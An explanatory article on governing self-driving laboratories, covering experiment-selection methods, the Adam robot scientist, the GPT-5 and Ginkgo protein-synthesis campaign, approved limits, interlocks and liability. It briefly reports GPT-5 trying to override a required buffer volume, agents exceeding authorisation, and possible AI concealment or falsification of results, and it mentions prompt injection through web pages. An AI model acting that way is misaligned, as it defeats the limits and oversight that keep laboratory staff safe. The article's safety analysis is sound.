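# Autonomous laboratories: how to govern closed-loop experiments and tell exploration from confirmation

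## What a closed-loop laboratory does

In a closed-loop laboratory, software chooses experiments, machines run them, and the results determine the next choice. Chemists and materials scientists usually call it a self-driving laboratory. The idea goes back to the robot scientists of the 2000s, which tested hypotheses about yeast genes. Later systems have searched for better catalysts, proteins and light-emitting crystals, and some now use a language model to plan the work. Such a laboratory can run thousands of experiments that no person individually chose. Its owners and overseers therefore have to decide how to keep those experiments within agreed bounds, and how much to believe a result found after so many attempts.

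In a closed-loop laboratory, the measurements change what happens next. *What is missing in autonomous discovery* (Maffettone, Friederich and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes self-driving laboratories from high-throughput experimentation, in which robots also process many samples quickly but human experts design the experiments or fix the list at the start. *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) divides a typical self-driving laboratory into automated instruments, an AI component that proposes experiments, and orchestration software that coordinates the two and manages the data.

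### One turn of the loop

A closed-loop laboratory works in campaigns, each a series of experiments towards one stated goal. In a study published in May 2026, PoLARIS, a platform from North Carolina State University and Brown University, ran a campaign to make lead-free nanocrystals brighter. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف*, the scientists first set the starting materials and the property to improve. The software then chose a ratio of ingredients, a temperature and a reaction time. The reaction took place in a small flowing droplet, instruments measured the light from the product, and the software used the reading to adjust the recipe for the next experiment. The platform ran 120 experiments in 12 hours.

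*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes the general cycle: represent the current state of knowledge, select an experiment, translate it into instructions the machines can execute, run it, collect and analyse the data, update the model, and repeat. Any of these steps can fail. Software may translate a sound design into the wrong instructions for a particular instrument. A robot may issue the right command but fail to carry it out. A correct statistical analysis may be applied to the wrong question.

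People set a campaign's approved limits by authorising its materials, conditions, budget and actions in advance, and the software is supposed to choose only within those limits. People also decide what counts as success, which for PoLARIS was brightness.

### How the software picks the next experiment

A handful of ingredients, each at ten possible levels, can give millions of recipes, which is too many to test. Lee and colleagues identify Bayesian optimisation as the most widely adopted solution, because it can find good conditions with relatively few experiments. In this method, a surrogate model fitted to the results so far predicts a value for every untested recipe and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. An acquisition function then combines the prediction and its uncertainty into a score, and the laboratory tests the recipe with the highest score next.

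A common acquisition function is expected improvement:

E[max(0, f(x) − best so far)]

Here f(x) is the value that recipe x would give, and E is the average over all the values the model allows for, weighted by their probability. A recipe that turns out worse than the current best counts as zero, not as a loss, since the laboratory keeps the old recipe anyway. Suppose the brightest sample so far scores 60 and three untested recipes remain:

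| Untested recipe | Predicted brightness | Uncertainty (standard deviation) | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 2 | 2.2 |
| B | 58 | 10 | 3.1 |
| C | 50 | 5 | 0.04 |

The laboratory tests recipe B next, although the model predicts that B will fall short of the current best. The prediction for B is very uncertain, so B has a fair chance of scoring far above 60, and the rule doesn't count how far below 60 it might fall. If the predictions follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the sum has the closed form (μ − best)·Φ(z) + σ·φ(z), where z = (μ − best)/σ, Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve falls below z, and φ(z) is the curve's height at z. For B, z is −0.2, and the formula gives −2 × 0.421 + 10 × 0.391, or about 3.1.

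Suppose the machines now make B and it scores 66, which becomes the new score to beat. Recipe A's forecast of 62, with little uncertainty, had looked attractive, but its expected improvement drops to about 0.02. If B had scored 50 instead, the model would have lowered its forecasts for similar recipes, and the machines would probably have made A next. The same rule therefore leads the laboratory to try unfamiliar recipes at some times and refine good ones at others, without a separate instruction for either.

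This procedure involves no hypothesis. The optimiser raises a number, and it can do so very efficiently without explaining why one crystal performs better than another.

### From optimiser to AI research agent

King keeps the term "AI Scientist" for systems that do have such an account. These systems propose explanations, derive testable consequences, run experiments that distinguish between the alternatives, and revise their beliefs. Most recent attempts rely on AI research agents, which are systems built on a language model that plan and carry out research steps with tools, either in software alone or through laboratory machines. An agent can read papers, write analysis code and suggest an ingredient that nobody put on the list. This wider range of actions also allows new kinds of error. King points out that a false sentence from a language model is merely undesirable, while a wrong command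 to a physical laboratory can damage equipment or endanger people.

The two kinds of system are hard to separate in practice. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden recently built a closed-loop system for yeast in which the language model did not write the hypotheses. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them*, the team assembled about 60,000 structured facts about yeast and looked for patterns in them using inductive logic programming, a method that searches facts for explicit logical rules. Combining those rules with measurements of the cells' chemistry gave 1,933 candidate hypotheses involving 16 amino acids, and the researchers tested hypotheses about five of those amino acids.

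The laboratory used the language model to design experiments. *Учёные запустили ИИ-лабораторию* (2026), an account on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes one agent built on GPT-4o that drafted an experiment plan, another that chose the most suitable version, and a third that translated it into instructions for the equipment. Robots grew ten cultures per condition for about 20 hours. Some predictions were correct, including that arginine would strengthen the effect of caffeine on growth. Others were wrong. Lysine was expected to make the yeast more vulnerable to high sugar, but it protected the cells. People still prepared the stock solutions, carried some plates between unconnected machines and checked the plans for safety.

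### Adam

The first well-documented system of this hypothesis-led kind was Adam, a robot scientist at Aberystwyth University in Wales. *The Automation of Science* (King, Rowland and colleagues, 2009) describes Adam's experiments on "orphan" enzymes in baker's yeast. Biologists believed these enzymes catalyse certain reactions in the cell but did not know which genes encode them.

Adam's software held a logical model of yeast metabolism covering roughly 1,200 genes and 800 metabolites. It used standard bioinformatics tools to propose a gene for an orphan enzyme, then deduced that, if the proposal were right, yeast without that gene should respond differently to certain metabolites added to its growth medium. Robots took the relevant deletion strains from a freezer, grew them alongside normal yeast, and measured the cloudiness of the cultures at least every half hour. The software compared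 the growth curves to determine whether they supported the hypothesis. Adam formulated and tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes this way.

Adam tested each hypothesis by calculating a p-value, the probability of seeing a result at least as strong as the observed one if there were no real effect. Its software measured how accurately it could tell the deletion strain from the normal strain by their responses to the added metabolites. It then assigned the strain labels at random many times and counted how often the accuracy was at least as high. If that happened in only 1 of 100 random labellings, the p-value would be 0.01. By convention, many scientists call a result "statistically significant" if its p-value is below 0.05. Twelve of Adam's hypotheses with no earlier evidence met this threshold.

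A result that passes the significance threshold when there is no real effect is a false positive. With a threshold of 0.05, about one in twenty tests of a non-existent effect will produce one. The p-value is therefore not the probability that the claim is wrong, and it accounts only for errors due to chance.

The team then checked Adam's conclusions in ways that Adam could not. Growth curves are indirect evidence, since a missing gene can slow a cell for many reasons. So the team took three genes that Adam had linked to one enzyme in the lysine pathway, purified the proteins they encode, and confirmed by hand that all three catalyse the reaction. The team also searched the literature on all 20 genes and found strong existing evidence for six of the hypotheses. Adam had treated those enzymes as orphans because its database was incomplete. The six hypotheses were therefore not new, but they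 gave the team an unplanned test of the method against known answers.

The individual results show that a p-value alone can't establish whether a hypothesis is correct. One of the three hypotheses that the hand assays confirmed had a p-value of 0.033, the weakest of all those that passed. Another hypothesis had a p-value below 0.0001, but the literature search found a possible error in it, because the gene, BCY1, already had a known regulatory function that could explain the odd growth by itself. The growth difference was almost certainly real, but the hypothesis may well have been wrong about its cause.

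People also did a lot of work before Adam started. The University of Cambridge credits Stephen Oliver and Pınar Pir with helping to build the model of metabolism and designing the basic experimental format, including media and growth conditions. Adam could then run unattended for a few days, though its makers advised keeping a technician nearby. They called the knowledge it produced modest but not trivial, which seems fair.

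### The OpenAI and Ginkgo campaign

In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks announced a far larger campaign on cell-free protein synthesis, with the language model GPT-5 designing the experiments. Cell-free synthesis makes proteins in a mixture of DNA, chemicals and cell lysate (machinery extracted from broken-open cells) instead of in living cells. The goal was to make one test protein at the lowest cost per gram. The protein fluoresces, so an instrument can gauge its quantity from its glow.

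The experiments ran in Ginkgo's cloud laboratory in Boston. A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory where robots and technicians run experiments for remote customers, who usually send their instructions as code. Universities have begun to build them too. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes one at Carnegie Mellon University with over 80 major instruments. Its software translates a goal written in ordinary language into instrument commands and simulates the run beforehand to check for hazards.

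Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, the companies' own paper, lay out the cycle. GPT-5 designed plates of 384 small wells, each plate holding 78 different mixtures in four copies, plus controls. A validation program rejected any design that called for reagents or volumes outside a predefined list. The machines mixed the reactions, incubated them, usually for 20 hours, and read the fluorescence. The yields went back to GPT-5, which wrote a notebook entry on what it had found and designed the next batch. There were six rounds:

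| Round | Plates | Mixtures | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 designed without any data; staff altered reagent stocks to make dispensing more precise |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | GPT-5 received the results of round 0 |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Staff began adding reagents that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | GPT-5 gained web access, analysis tools, fuller data and the leading paper in the field; staff changed the DNA template and improved the lysate |
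| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | Much the same set-up as round 3 |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | Staff selected designs by scoring GPT-5's reasoning against an expert rubric |

The paper gives inconsistent figures for the size of the experiment. It reports a total of 480 plates and 29,527 mixtures for the six rounds, though the mixtures in the table add up to 28,008. Elsewhere it cites over 580 plates and 36,000 mixtures. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) uses these larger figures.

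Smith and colleagues claim a cost of $422 per gram, 40% below the previous best of $698, with a 27% higher yield. They took the $698 from figures published by Olsen and colleagues and did not run that group's recipe alongside their own. The two groups prepared their lysate separately, so some of the gap could come from the lysate rather than the recipe.

It is also hard to say how much of the gain is due to GPT-5. Performance jumped in round 3, when the model received new tools and a rival's paper and the staff improved two of the main ingredients. Smith and colleagues attribute the jump to these changes together, and the design of the campaign makes it impossible to separate their effects. Cost per litre of reaction fell from $1,676 to about $1,280, and by a rough calculation from the paper's prices, more than four-fifths of that fall came from using less lysate and DNA. The standard protocol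 dispensed both in constant amounts, and Ginkgo's staff wrote the protocols. The search over mixtures could keep the yield high despite the smaller amounts, which is a real achievement but a narrower one than the headline claim.

Smith and colleagues describe human intervention as largely limited to preparing, loading and unloading materials, but they also report that staff wrote every machine protocol, decided which of GPT-5's suggested reagents to buy, tested stock solutions by hand, and repeated the best reactions manually in tubes. The work also relied on a validation program, and only two of the 480 plates had fundamental design flaws. In one, GPT-5 had tried to override a required buffer volume to make room for other reagents, and the team tightened the check afterwards. In the other, a unit-conversion bug left every well with only glucose and ribose.

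It is unclear how well the recipes work for other proteins. The team tried one of its best mixtures on twelve others, and it produced enough of six to see with a standard laboratory stain.

### Exploratory and confirmatory work

After the later rounds, Smith and colleagues had GPT-5 look for patterns in the data. One pattern concerned spermidine, a cheap additive. In round 5, mixtures with spermidine had a median yield of 0.253 grams per litre, and mixtures without it 0.131. This does not show that spermidine caused the higher yield, because nobody had set out to test it. The thousands of mixtures differed in many ingredients at once, and GPT-5 had chosen which of them got spermidine. It may have tended to choose mixtures that were already good. The team called such observations plausible and said they needed further experiments.

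This result is exploratory, meaning that someone chose the claim or the analysis after seeing the data that support it. Science needs exploratory work to generate ideas, which confirmatory work then tests. A confirmatory run for spermidine would use one fixed mixture and add the substance to randomly chosen wells but not to the rest. The number of wells, the comparison and the stopping point would all be set before the machines start. The result could then contradict the claim, whereas the original pattern could not, because the claim was based on it.

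The distinction between exploration and confirmation depends on the order of events, not on whether a person or a machine did the work. Adam stated its hypotheses before it grew the yeast, so its growth experiments had the basic structure of a test. The $422 figure falls between the two. The team did more than take the top score from a plate, because it repeated its leading mixtures in fresh reactions. But it then put forward the mixture that came out cheapest in those reactions, so the same measurements picked the winner and supplied its score. The choice probably matters little here, since even the most expensive of the six mixtures in the team's final list, at $470, costs about a third less than the published $698.

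### Whether any system has made a discovery end to end

*Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, July 2026), a roadmap by researchers from across the field, concluded that there was no verified case of an agent making a genuinely novel discovery and validating it experimentally by itself from start to finish. It argues that each of the leading efforts falls short in a different way. The systems that reason most independently leave the physical experiments to people. Those that synthesise materials most independently have had their claims to novelty contested, as happened to the A-Lab, a robotic materials laboratory. Those that close the whole loop without people do so only on computers.

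King, writing a month later, maintains that Adam discovered new knowledge autonomously in 2009. He led the team that built Adam, so he is hardly neutral, but his position conflicts with the roadmap's less than it seems to. Adam formed hypotheses and tested them physically, which meets the first half of the roadmap's standard. It misses the second half because the evidence that settled the lysine genes came from assays that people ran by hand, and people had to read the literature to find out which of Adam's hypotheses were new.

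Two later projects come closer but do not change the conclusion. The Chalmers system used physical experiments in the loop to find interactions in yeast that its makers regard as previously underexplored, but people chose which hypotheses to test and carried out part of the work. In the second project, Google and the company Molecule.one found a chemical reaction. UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says that the AI system took three days to produce an idea and a detailed plan, and that a robotic laboratory ran 384 experiments after chemists had adjusted the plan. The reaction did not work as expected. Chemists traced the failure to two incompatible ingredients present in nearly all the experiments, a problem that neither they nor the AI had spotted beforehand. With a replacement ingredient and other adjustments, 37 of the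 next 96 attempts succeeded, and the team published a preprint reporting that the reaction works on a broad range of starting compounds. The idea came from the AI system and may well prove new, but without the chemists' diagnosis the first 384 experiments would have produced almost nothing useful.

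## Deciding how much the system may do alone

In the Ginkgo campaign, GPT-5 chose the mixtures, but Ginkgo's staff decided which new reagents to buy. Adam could run unattended for days within an experimental format that people had designed. Anyone who sets up a closed-loop laboratory has to divide the decisions between people and the system, and this is easier to do for one action at a time than for the system as a whole. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues propose that an agent's autonomy for each action should match that action's cost, risk and reversibility, and should rise only as auditable evidence of reliability builds up.

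### Rating each action

The work starts with a list of everything the software can cause to happen, including actions that nobody expects it to need. The people in charge then rate each action and decide whether to let it run freely, require approval or bar it. For a robot that synthesises small molecules, part of the list might look like this:

| Action | Cost | Hazard | Can staff undo it? | Decision |
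|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-analyse stored data | Almost none | None | Yes | Runs freely |
| Measure a sample again | Instrument time | Low | No, but it uses little sample | Runs freely up to a set number |
| Run a reaction with approved materials and conditions | Reagents and a few hours | Known in advance | No, but they can repeat it | Runs freely |
| Use a material that is not on the approved list | Usually small | Unknown until someone checks | No | Needs approval |
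| Order a chemical | Varies | Depends on the chemical | Only until it ships | Needs approval |
| Change a limit or silence an alarm | None | Weakens the protection against every other hazard | Perhaps too late | Barred |

The ratings don't reduce to a single score. For example, changing a limit costs nothing and takes only a moment, but it is the most dangerous action in the table.

The quantity of material also matters, but more in chemistry than in microbiology. Tobias and Wahab (2025) point out in *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* that closed-loop laboratories typically handle small amounts, which limits the scale of most chemical accidents. A cap on volume gives much less protection in a microbiology laboratory, because organisms can multiply after they escape. Some limits also have to apply to a day's work or a shared container, since fifty reactions that are each harmless may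 produce waste that is dangerous when collected in one bottle.

### Published scales of autonomy

Published scales usually grade the whole laboratory. Several descend from the scale that SAE International, an engineering standards body, wrote for self-driving cars. Beal and Rogers (2020), in *Levels of autonomy in synthetic biology engineering*, carried it over to biology by treating the investigator as the driver and the equipment as the vehicle. Tobias and Wahab summarise a five-level version:

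| Level | What runs without people | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assisted operation | Single laboratory tasks | Liquid-handling robots |
| 2. Partial autonomy | Some intellectual work, such as drafting protocols | Aquarium, a workflow-planning program |
| 3. Conditional autonomy | Whole cycles of experiment and analysis, except for anomalies | The mobile robotic chemist |
| 4. High autonomy | The same, plus revising hypotheses in the light of results | Adam |
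| 5. Full autonomy | Everything after people set a broad goal | None yet |

Scales with almost the same level names can rate the same machine differently. The mobile robotic chemist moved around an ordinary laboratory operating the equipment and ran 688 experiments in eight days. Tobias and Wahab's table puts it at level 3, while *Cross-disciplinary perspectives on the potential for artificial intelligence across chemistry* puts it at level 4. The first scale requires a level 4 system to revise hypotheses, and the second requires it to adapt to unusual conditions.

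*Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* also notes that people often conflate automation with autonomy. Tobias and Wahab describe an alternative scale that avoids this by grading hardware and software separately. The software grade depends partly on who sets the search space, the variables and values the system may explore. People set it at every grade except the highest, where the computer does. The move to that grade matters most for safety, because a system that sets its own search space has no approved limits unless someone imposes them separately.

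Ferreira da Silva and colleagues use a shorter ladder with three rungs: tool, analyst and scientist. A tool carries out well-defined tasks under direct supervision, an analyst works within boundaries that people set, and a scientist forms hypotheses and proposes new lines of inquiry. The ladder measures intellectual independence but not what the system can physically do, so a "tool" that controls a furnace could cause more physical harm than a "scientist" that works only on stored data. King puts agents that carry out computational research and laboratories that run physical experiments in separate classes. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* adds a category of "dark laboratories" for facilities designed to keep running for long periods and handle their own faults, a property that the other schemes mostly neglect.

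The level definitions also leave out hazard. A level 4 system that blends food colourings needs less supervision than a level 2 system that plans work with a toxic gas. Safety officers therefore can't decide what to permit from the level alone, though it can help buyers compare products.

### Approved limits

Approved limits turn the ratings into rules that software can check before any equipment moves. A materials list should specify concentrations as well as substances, and the temperature ceiling may need to differ between materials. Quantities need a cap per run and a cap on the total. Purchases need a budget, and each new item needs approval, because a cheap chemical can be dangerous.

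Network access also needs limits on which sources the system may read, where it may send data, and which machines accept its commands. A web page can contain text that a language model treats as an instruction. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues favour permissions that last for a single tool call, so that an agent never holds broad, long-lived access.

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes a University of Toronto laboratory with limits of this kind built in. An agent controlled measurements on an instrument that separates a mixture and identifies its components by mass. After an expert described what the campaign needed, the agent drafted the limits, including the measure of success, the instrument method, the number of injections and the permitted samples. The expert approved these once and separately switched on the agent's access. The agent could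 then choose and submit measurements without approval for each one.

The agent had no direct connection to the instrument. Programs checked in turn whether someone had pressed the emergency stop, the request fell within the limits, the sample existed, the method was on an approved list, and the instrument was free. The campaign compared six oxidants for making an organic dye, using 28 small samples. The programs refused 12 requests, all in the first 52 minutes, including one submitted before the researcher had enabled the agent's access. Later the agent worked for 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from the researcher, submitting 13 samples and analysing 16 results.

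The weak point was the record of the limits. About 20 minutes after approving a maximum of 20 injections, the researcher asked for measurements of every sample and raised the maximum to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went straight into the campaign record, outside the approval process. This change was harmless, but a harmful one could have been made in the same way. Twelve other injections took place outside the campaign and did not count towards its limit.

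Tobias and Wahab want strict barriers that prevent any changes to plans and code after people approve them. But researchers will have good reasons to change a campaign halfway through, and if the approval process doesn't allow amendments, staff will be tempted to bypass it.

A tight limit need not make the system much less effective. Liu and colleagues replayed the stored measurements to the agent under different injection limits. The agent reached the best sample at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order, and found it in every replay with a limit of eight or more. This was an easy search, though, since the best oxidant gave more than ten times as much product signal as any other. The agent also controlled only measurements, which are among the least hazardous jobs in a chemistry laboratory.

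A limit that exists only in an AI system's instructions is much weaker than one that separate software enforces. AutoLabs, a system from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, turns a chemist's request into a procedure for a liquid-handling robot. It relies on its written instructions to stay within the instrument's constraints. Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *AutoLabs* that these instructions do not guarantee compliance, especially in long conversations and unusual cases, so a person must verify the steps before the robot runs them. Several AI developers also reported in 2026 that their agents had gone beyond what they were authorised to do.

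### An example: a solvent outside the list

Suppose a synthesis robot has three approved solvents, which all boil above 100 °C, and a temperature limit of 90 °C. One starting material dissolves poorly, so the agent proposes acetone. Acetone is not on the approved list, so the checking program refuses the request before any pump moves. The agent may pick a listed solvent or ask for an exception while the campaign continues with other experiments.

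The request goes to a chemist who knows the equipment. Acetone boils at 56 °C and its vapour catches fire easily, so the 90 °C ceiling that suited the three listed solvents is too high for it, particularly in a sealed vial. If the chemist added acetone to the list without lowering the ceiling, the system would be allowed to heat it well past its boiling point. The chemist also has to find out whether acetone damages the robot's seals and tubing, whether it reacts with anything else in the campaign, and whether it can go into the same waste bottle.

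The chemist can then refuse, allow one small trial with someone present, or amend the limits. An amendment might permit acetone up to a stated volume and only below 40 °C, with a matching change to the heater's independent cut-off. Once staff have tested the new settings, the system can use acetone within those limits without asking again. The lab keeps the request, the decision and the reasons on file.

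### Interlocks and emergency stops

Checking programs can contain mistakes, like the gap that let GPT-5's buffer override through in the Ginkgo campaign, and they can receive false readings. Serious hazards therefore need interlocks, which are physical safeguards that prevent a dangerous state whatever the AI system commands. A thermal cut-off with its own sensor disconnects a heater above a set temperature. A switch on an enclosure door stops the robot arm when someone opens it. The AI system should not be able to adjust or reset either safeguard.

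Ferreira da Silva and colleagues observe that an agent can reason correctly from false information about the world, and they recommend checking actions with serious consequences against independent measurements that the agent does not control. If a temperature probe slips out of a vessel, for example, the agent receives a low reading and reasonably requests more heat. A second program reading the same probe would approve the request, which is why a separate sensor is important.

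Tobias and Wahab also want a human supervisor with the power to pause or end any autonomous experiment, for instance through a "kill switch", on evidence of malicious behaviour, such as an AI system's attempts to conceal or falsify experimental details. It matters what the switch stops, because blocking an agent's next request does not cool a vessel that is already hot. In the Toronto system, the emergency stop overrides the agent's permissions, while the laboratory keeps control of operations already in progress.

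Cutting all power can make things worse if it also stops cooling, stirring or ventilation. Each instrument needs a defined safe state, and staff need to test that the emergency stop puts the instrument in that state even when the network is down. Customers use cloud laboratories remotely, and Tobias and Wahab note that a knowledgeable person is less likely to notice a mishap developing there in time to intervene. The facility's staff therefore need the authority to stop a customer's run.

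### How well AI systems judge hazards

Much of this work would be easier if an AI system could reliably recognise hazards by itself. Tobias and Wahab encourage developers to have their systems import and use the safety information for each experiment, but they would not leave safety to AI alone.

LabSafety Bench tests how well language models, including some that read images, judge laboratory hazards. It has 765 multiple-choice questions based on US workplace-safety rules and 404 realistic scenarios in which a model must identify hazards or predict the consequences of unsafe actions. In the published evaluation of 19 models, none scored above 70% on identifying hazards in the scenarios, although the best did considerably better on the multiple-choice questions. The scenarios are closer to real laboratory work, where nobody supplies a short list of possible answers. Newer models have since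 overtaken those models, so the 70% figure is a poor guide to current systems. Even a model with a very high average score could reliably overlook one rare but severe hazard.

The AutoLabs study tested only whether an AI system can write a correct procedure. Panapitiya and colleagues set five tasks, from preparing eight simple calibration samples to a timed synthesis across several plates, and compared the output with procedures they had written by hand. They tested 20 configurations, and *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that they ran each one ten times. On complex tasks, errors in chemical amounts were over 85% smaller in configurations with o3-mini, a model trained to reason in steps, than in those without a reasoning model. The best F1 scores on the multi-plate syntheses exceeded 0.89, where 1 means a procedure has every required step and no wrong ones.

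The team also compared two kinds of self-check. In a guided check, the model looks for one known type of error at a time, such as the wrong array of vials. In an unguided check, it reviews the whole procedure up to five times for any mistake. Guided checks improved the steps of the procedure, while unguided checks were better at catching wrong amounts but sometimes introduced needless steps, such as repeated additions of water. A model that checks its own work may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error.

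Rock-Torcivia reports that results improved significantly when an expert systems engineer worked with AutoLabs, but the expert still overlooked some errors, including missing stir-rate commands, caps assigned to the wrong plate, and a delay that disabled a timed experiment. When non-experts answered the system's clarifying questions, the results were less accurate than when the system worked alone. The study covered one instrument in one laboratory, and the robot fully executed only two of the five experiments. Its results are still a reason to consider who the human in the loop is, since a person who can't judge the system's output may make it worse.

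### Whether people should approve every experiment

Tobias and Wahab want the responsible people to review and approve all experimental plans and executable code. They argue that AI isn't yet trustworthy enough to take charge of safety, and that close human involvement keeps someone answerable for any harm. To make this review manageable, they ask developers to provide visual symbols and short summaries in plain language.

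Even with good summaries, the volume of experiments is a problem. PoLARIS ran one every six minutes. At two minutes per mixture, a person would have needed 250 hours, or about six working weeks, to review the 7,502 mixtures in the first round of the GPT-5 campaign. Reviewers also have little reason to stay alert when nearly everything is fine. Only two of that campaign's 480 plates had fundamental design flaws, so someone who approved every plate unread would have been right more than 99% of the time. Approval can easily become a formality, and may even do harm, because colleagues who see a signature will assume that somebody checked the design.

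Supporters of greater autonomy reply that people should approve limits and exceptions instead of each recipe. The Toronto system works this way, and the Ginkgo campaign came close to it. An expert can spend a whole day on the limits for a campaign, but nobody could spend that long on every recipe.

This arrangement works only if every experiment within the limits is safe, and hazards often come from combinations. Two ingredients can each belong on the list and still react badly together. In the Google and Molecule.one project, neither the AI system nor the chemists spotted the incompatible pair of ingredients in advance. That mistake only spoiled the reaction, but a hazardous combination could have been missed in the same way. No person would have looked at it again, because an experiment within the limits triggers no exception.

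It also assumes that the limits hold, which the unofficial amendment in Toronto puts in doubt. And it assumes that exceptions are rare. The 12 refusals in Toronto caused little trouble because software handled them, but if each had gone to a person, they would have interrupted someone about every four minutes. Finally, whoever receives an exception must know enough to judge it, and the AutoLabs results suggest that a willing non-expert does not.

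For repetitive, low-hazard work, approving limits and exceptions still seems better than approving every experiment, because reviewing each one would become a formality. A laboratory can test whether this approach works by reading a random sample of the experiments that ran without approval. It can also add proposals with known faults to the review queue and count how many the reviewers catch. Actions that are both hazardous and irreversible should still require individual approval, and a well-designed campaign should have few enough of them for someone to read each one properly.

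### Evidence for raising autonomy

Most organisations still supervise their AI agents closely. In a study of agents in everyday use, cited by Ferreira da Silva and colleagues, most ran only a handful of steps before a person intervened. A laboratory that wants to give its software more autonomy can begin by letting it propose actions while people still decide, then comparing its proposals with their decisions. It can also test the workflow on a digital twin, a computer model of the equipment and its physics, before using real instruments. The evaluation should cover whether the system got the right answer and how it behaved, including whether it recovered from failures and kept to its budget.

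A record without serious errors is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If each run has probability p of a serious error, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 300 runs without a serious error, the true rate could therefore still plausibly be as high as 1%, or roughly one error in every 12-hour session at PoLARIS's pace. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without a serious error. A 1% rate may be acceptable for wasted samples but not for fires, and few laboratories could do enough runs to show that fires are sufficiently rare. Severe hazards therefore need interlocks, however good the software's record is.

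The calculation also holds only if future runs resemble past ones, and they may not if the material, instrument or model version is new. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues want laboratories to version, evaluate and retire AI models as carefully as instruments, and never to replace one in a running workflow without notice. After any change of material, instrument or model, the affected actions should require approval again until there is new evidence. The laboratory should also decide in advance which events will withdraw a permission, such as a failed interlock test or a breach of the limits, so that nobody has to argue about it during a campaign.

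## Assigning responsibility and finding the rules that apply

Approved limits and emergency stops work only if someone is responsible for them, and a closed-loop campaign can involve several organisations. A developer supplies the AI model, a customer sets the goal, an operator runs the machines, and a host institution controls the building. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues describe accountability as diffuse when agents act across institutions, and they list liability for failures that cross institutional boundaries as an unresolved problem. The organisations can agree on much of this before a campaign starts. They must also find out which laws apply, and legislators wrote most of those laws with factories, consumer products or human chemists in mind.

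### Naming who answers for each decision

Tobias and Wahab want every autonomous experiment to have people who understand it and are accountable for it. A lab could do this by listing the campaign's decisions and naming a person responsible for each. That person must know enough to judge the decision and have the power to stop the work, because otherwise the list would only help an investigator assign blame.

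| Decision or duty | Who would usually answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The campaign's goal, and accurate information about any materials sent in | Customer | Knows what it wants and what it is shipping |
| Approved limits, checking programs and emergency stops | Laboratory operator | Knows the equipment and can halt it |
| Premises, permits, waste and staffing at night | Host institution | Controls the site |
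| The model's known weaknesses, and notice of new versions | Model developer | Others can't see inside the model |
| Software that connects the agent to the instruments | Whoever the contract names | Customer and operator may each assume the other checked it |

One organisation can fill several of these roles. In the GPT-5 campaign, Ginkgo both ran the laboratory and wrote the machine protocols. Tobias and Wahab expect cloud laboratories to offer their own AI agents to customers who describe what they want in plain language. The operator would then supply both the planner and the machines, and a customer with little scientific training could hardly take responsibility for the plan.

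The US rules on good laboratory practice already require a named person, the study director, for every animal or laboratory safety study that supports a drug application. This scientist is responsible for how the study runs and how its results are interpreted, even when several organisations carry out the work. A closed-loop campaign could have a director with the same powers.

### A harmful reaction at a remote site

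Tobias and Wahab give the example of faulty AI-generated code that causes a cloud laboratory to mislabel or misload materials, which then react to form something noxious. Suppose a university's agent sends such code to a laboratory abroad. The plain-language summary names the right substances, so the university's chemist approves it, but the code sends the robot to the wrong container. The operator's checking program confirms that both substances are on the approved list but doesn't check whether they are safe together. The robot mixes them at night, and a technician who comes in to clear a fault breathes the fumes.

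Nobody predicted this mixture, but several parties could have foreseen part of the problem. The developer knew that its model sometimes writes faulty code, but didn't know which chemicals the laboratory stocked. The chemist would have seen the danger if the summary had been generated from the actual container positions in the code. The operator knew what was in every container and which of its stocks were incompatible, so it was best placed to foresee the reaction. The host institution knew that technicians worked alone at night.

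Far fewer people could have stopped it. The developer could not see the run, and the chemist was in another country. The operator could have scanned each container before use, checked combinations of substances as well as single ones, or fitted a gas alarm that kept the door locked. Most of the practical responsibility therefore falls on the operator. This would change if the customer had shipped a mislabelled substance, because even a good check would have relied on false information. It would also change if the developer had replaced the model the day before without notice, because the operator's earlier tests would no longer have been reliable.

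Legal liability may fall differently. No legal system holds machines liable, as Tobias and Wahab point out, so the technician needs a claim against a person or an organisation. In the United States, an injured employee can usually collect workers' compensation without proving fault, but in return can't normally sue the employer. The technician could still sue the university or the developer, but would generally have to show negligence or a defective product.

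The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. The technician would have to prove a defect, the injury and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless. The directive doesn't cover damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes, so the operator couldn't use it to recover the cost of a ruined robot. The contract should settle in advance who bears that cost, but it can't take away the technician's rights.

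Tobias and Wahab regard liability as a powerful deterrent, and they worry that people will blame an accident on "AI or machine failure" and leave the injured without recourse. But the deterrent is weak if the injured person can't find out whose error caused the harm, so the contract should also require each organisation to keep its logs and hand them over after an accident.

### The research exemptions in the EU AI Act

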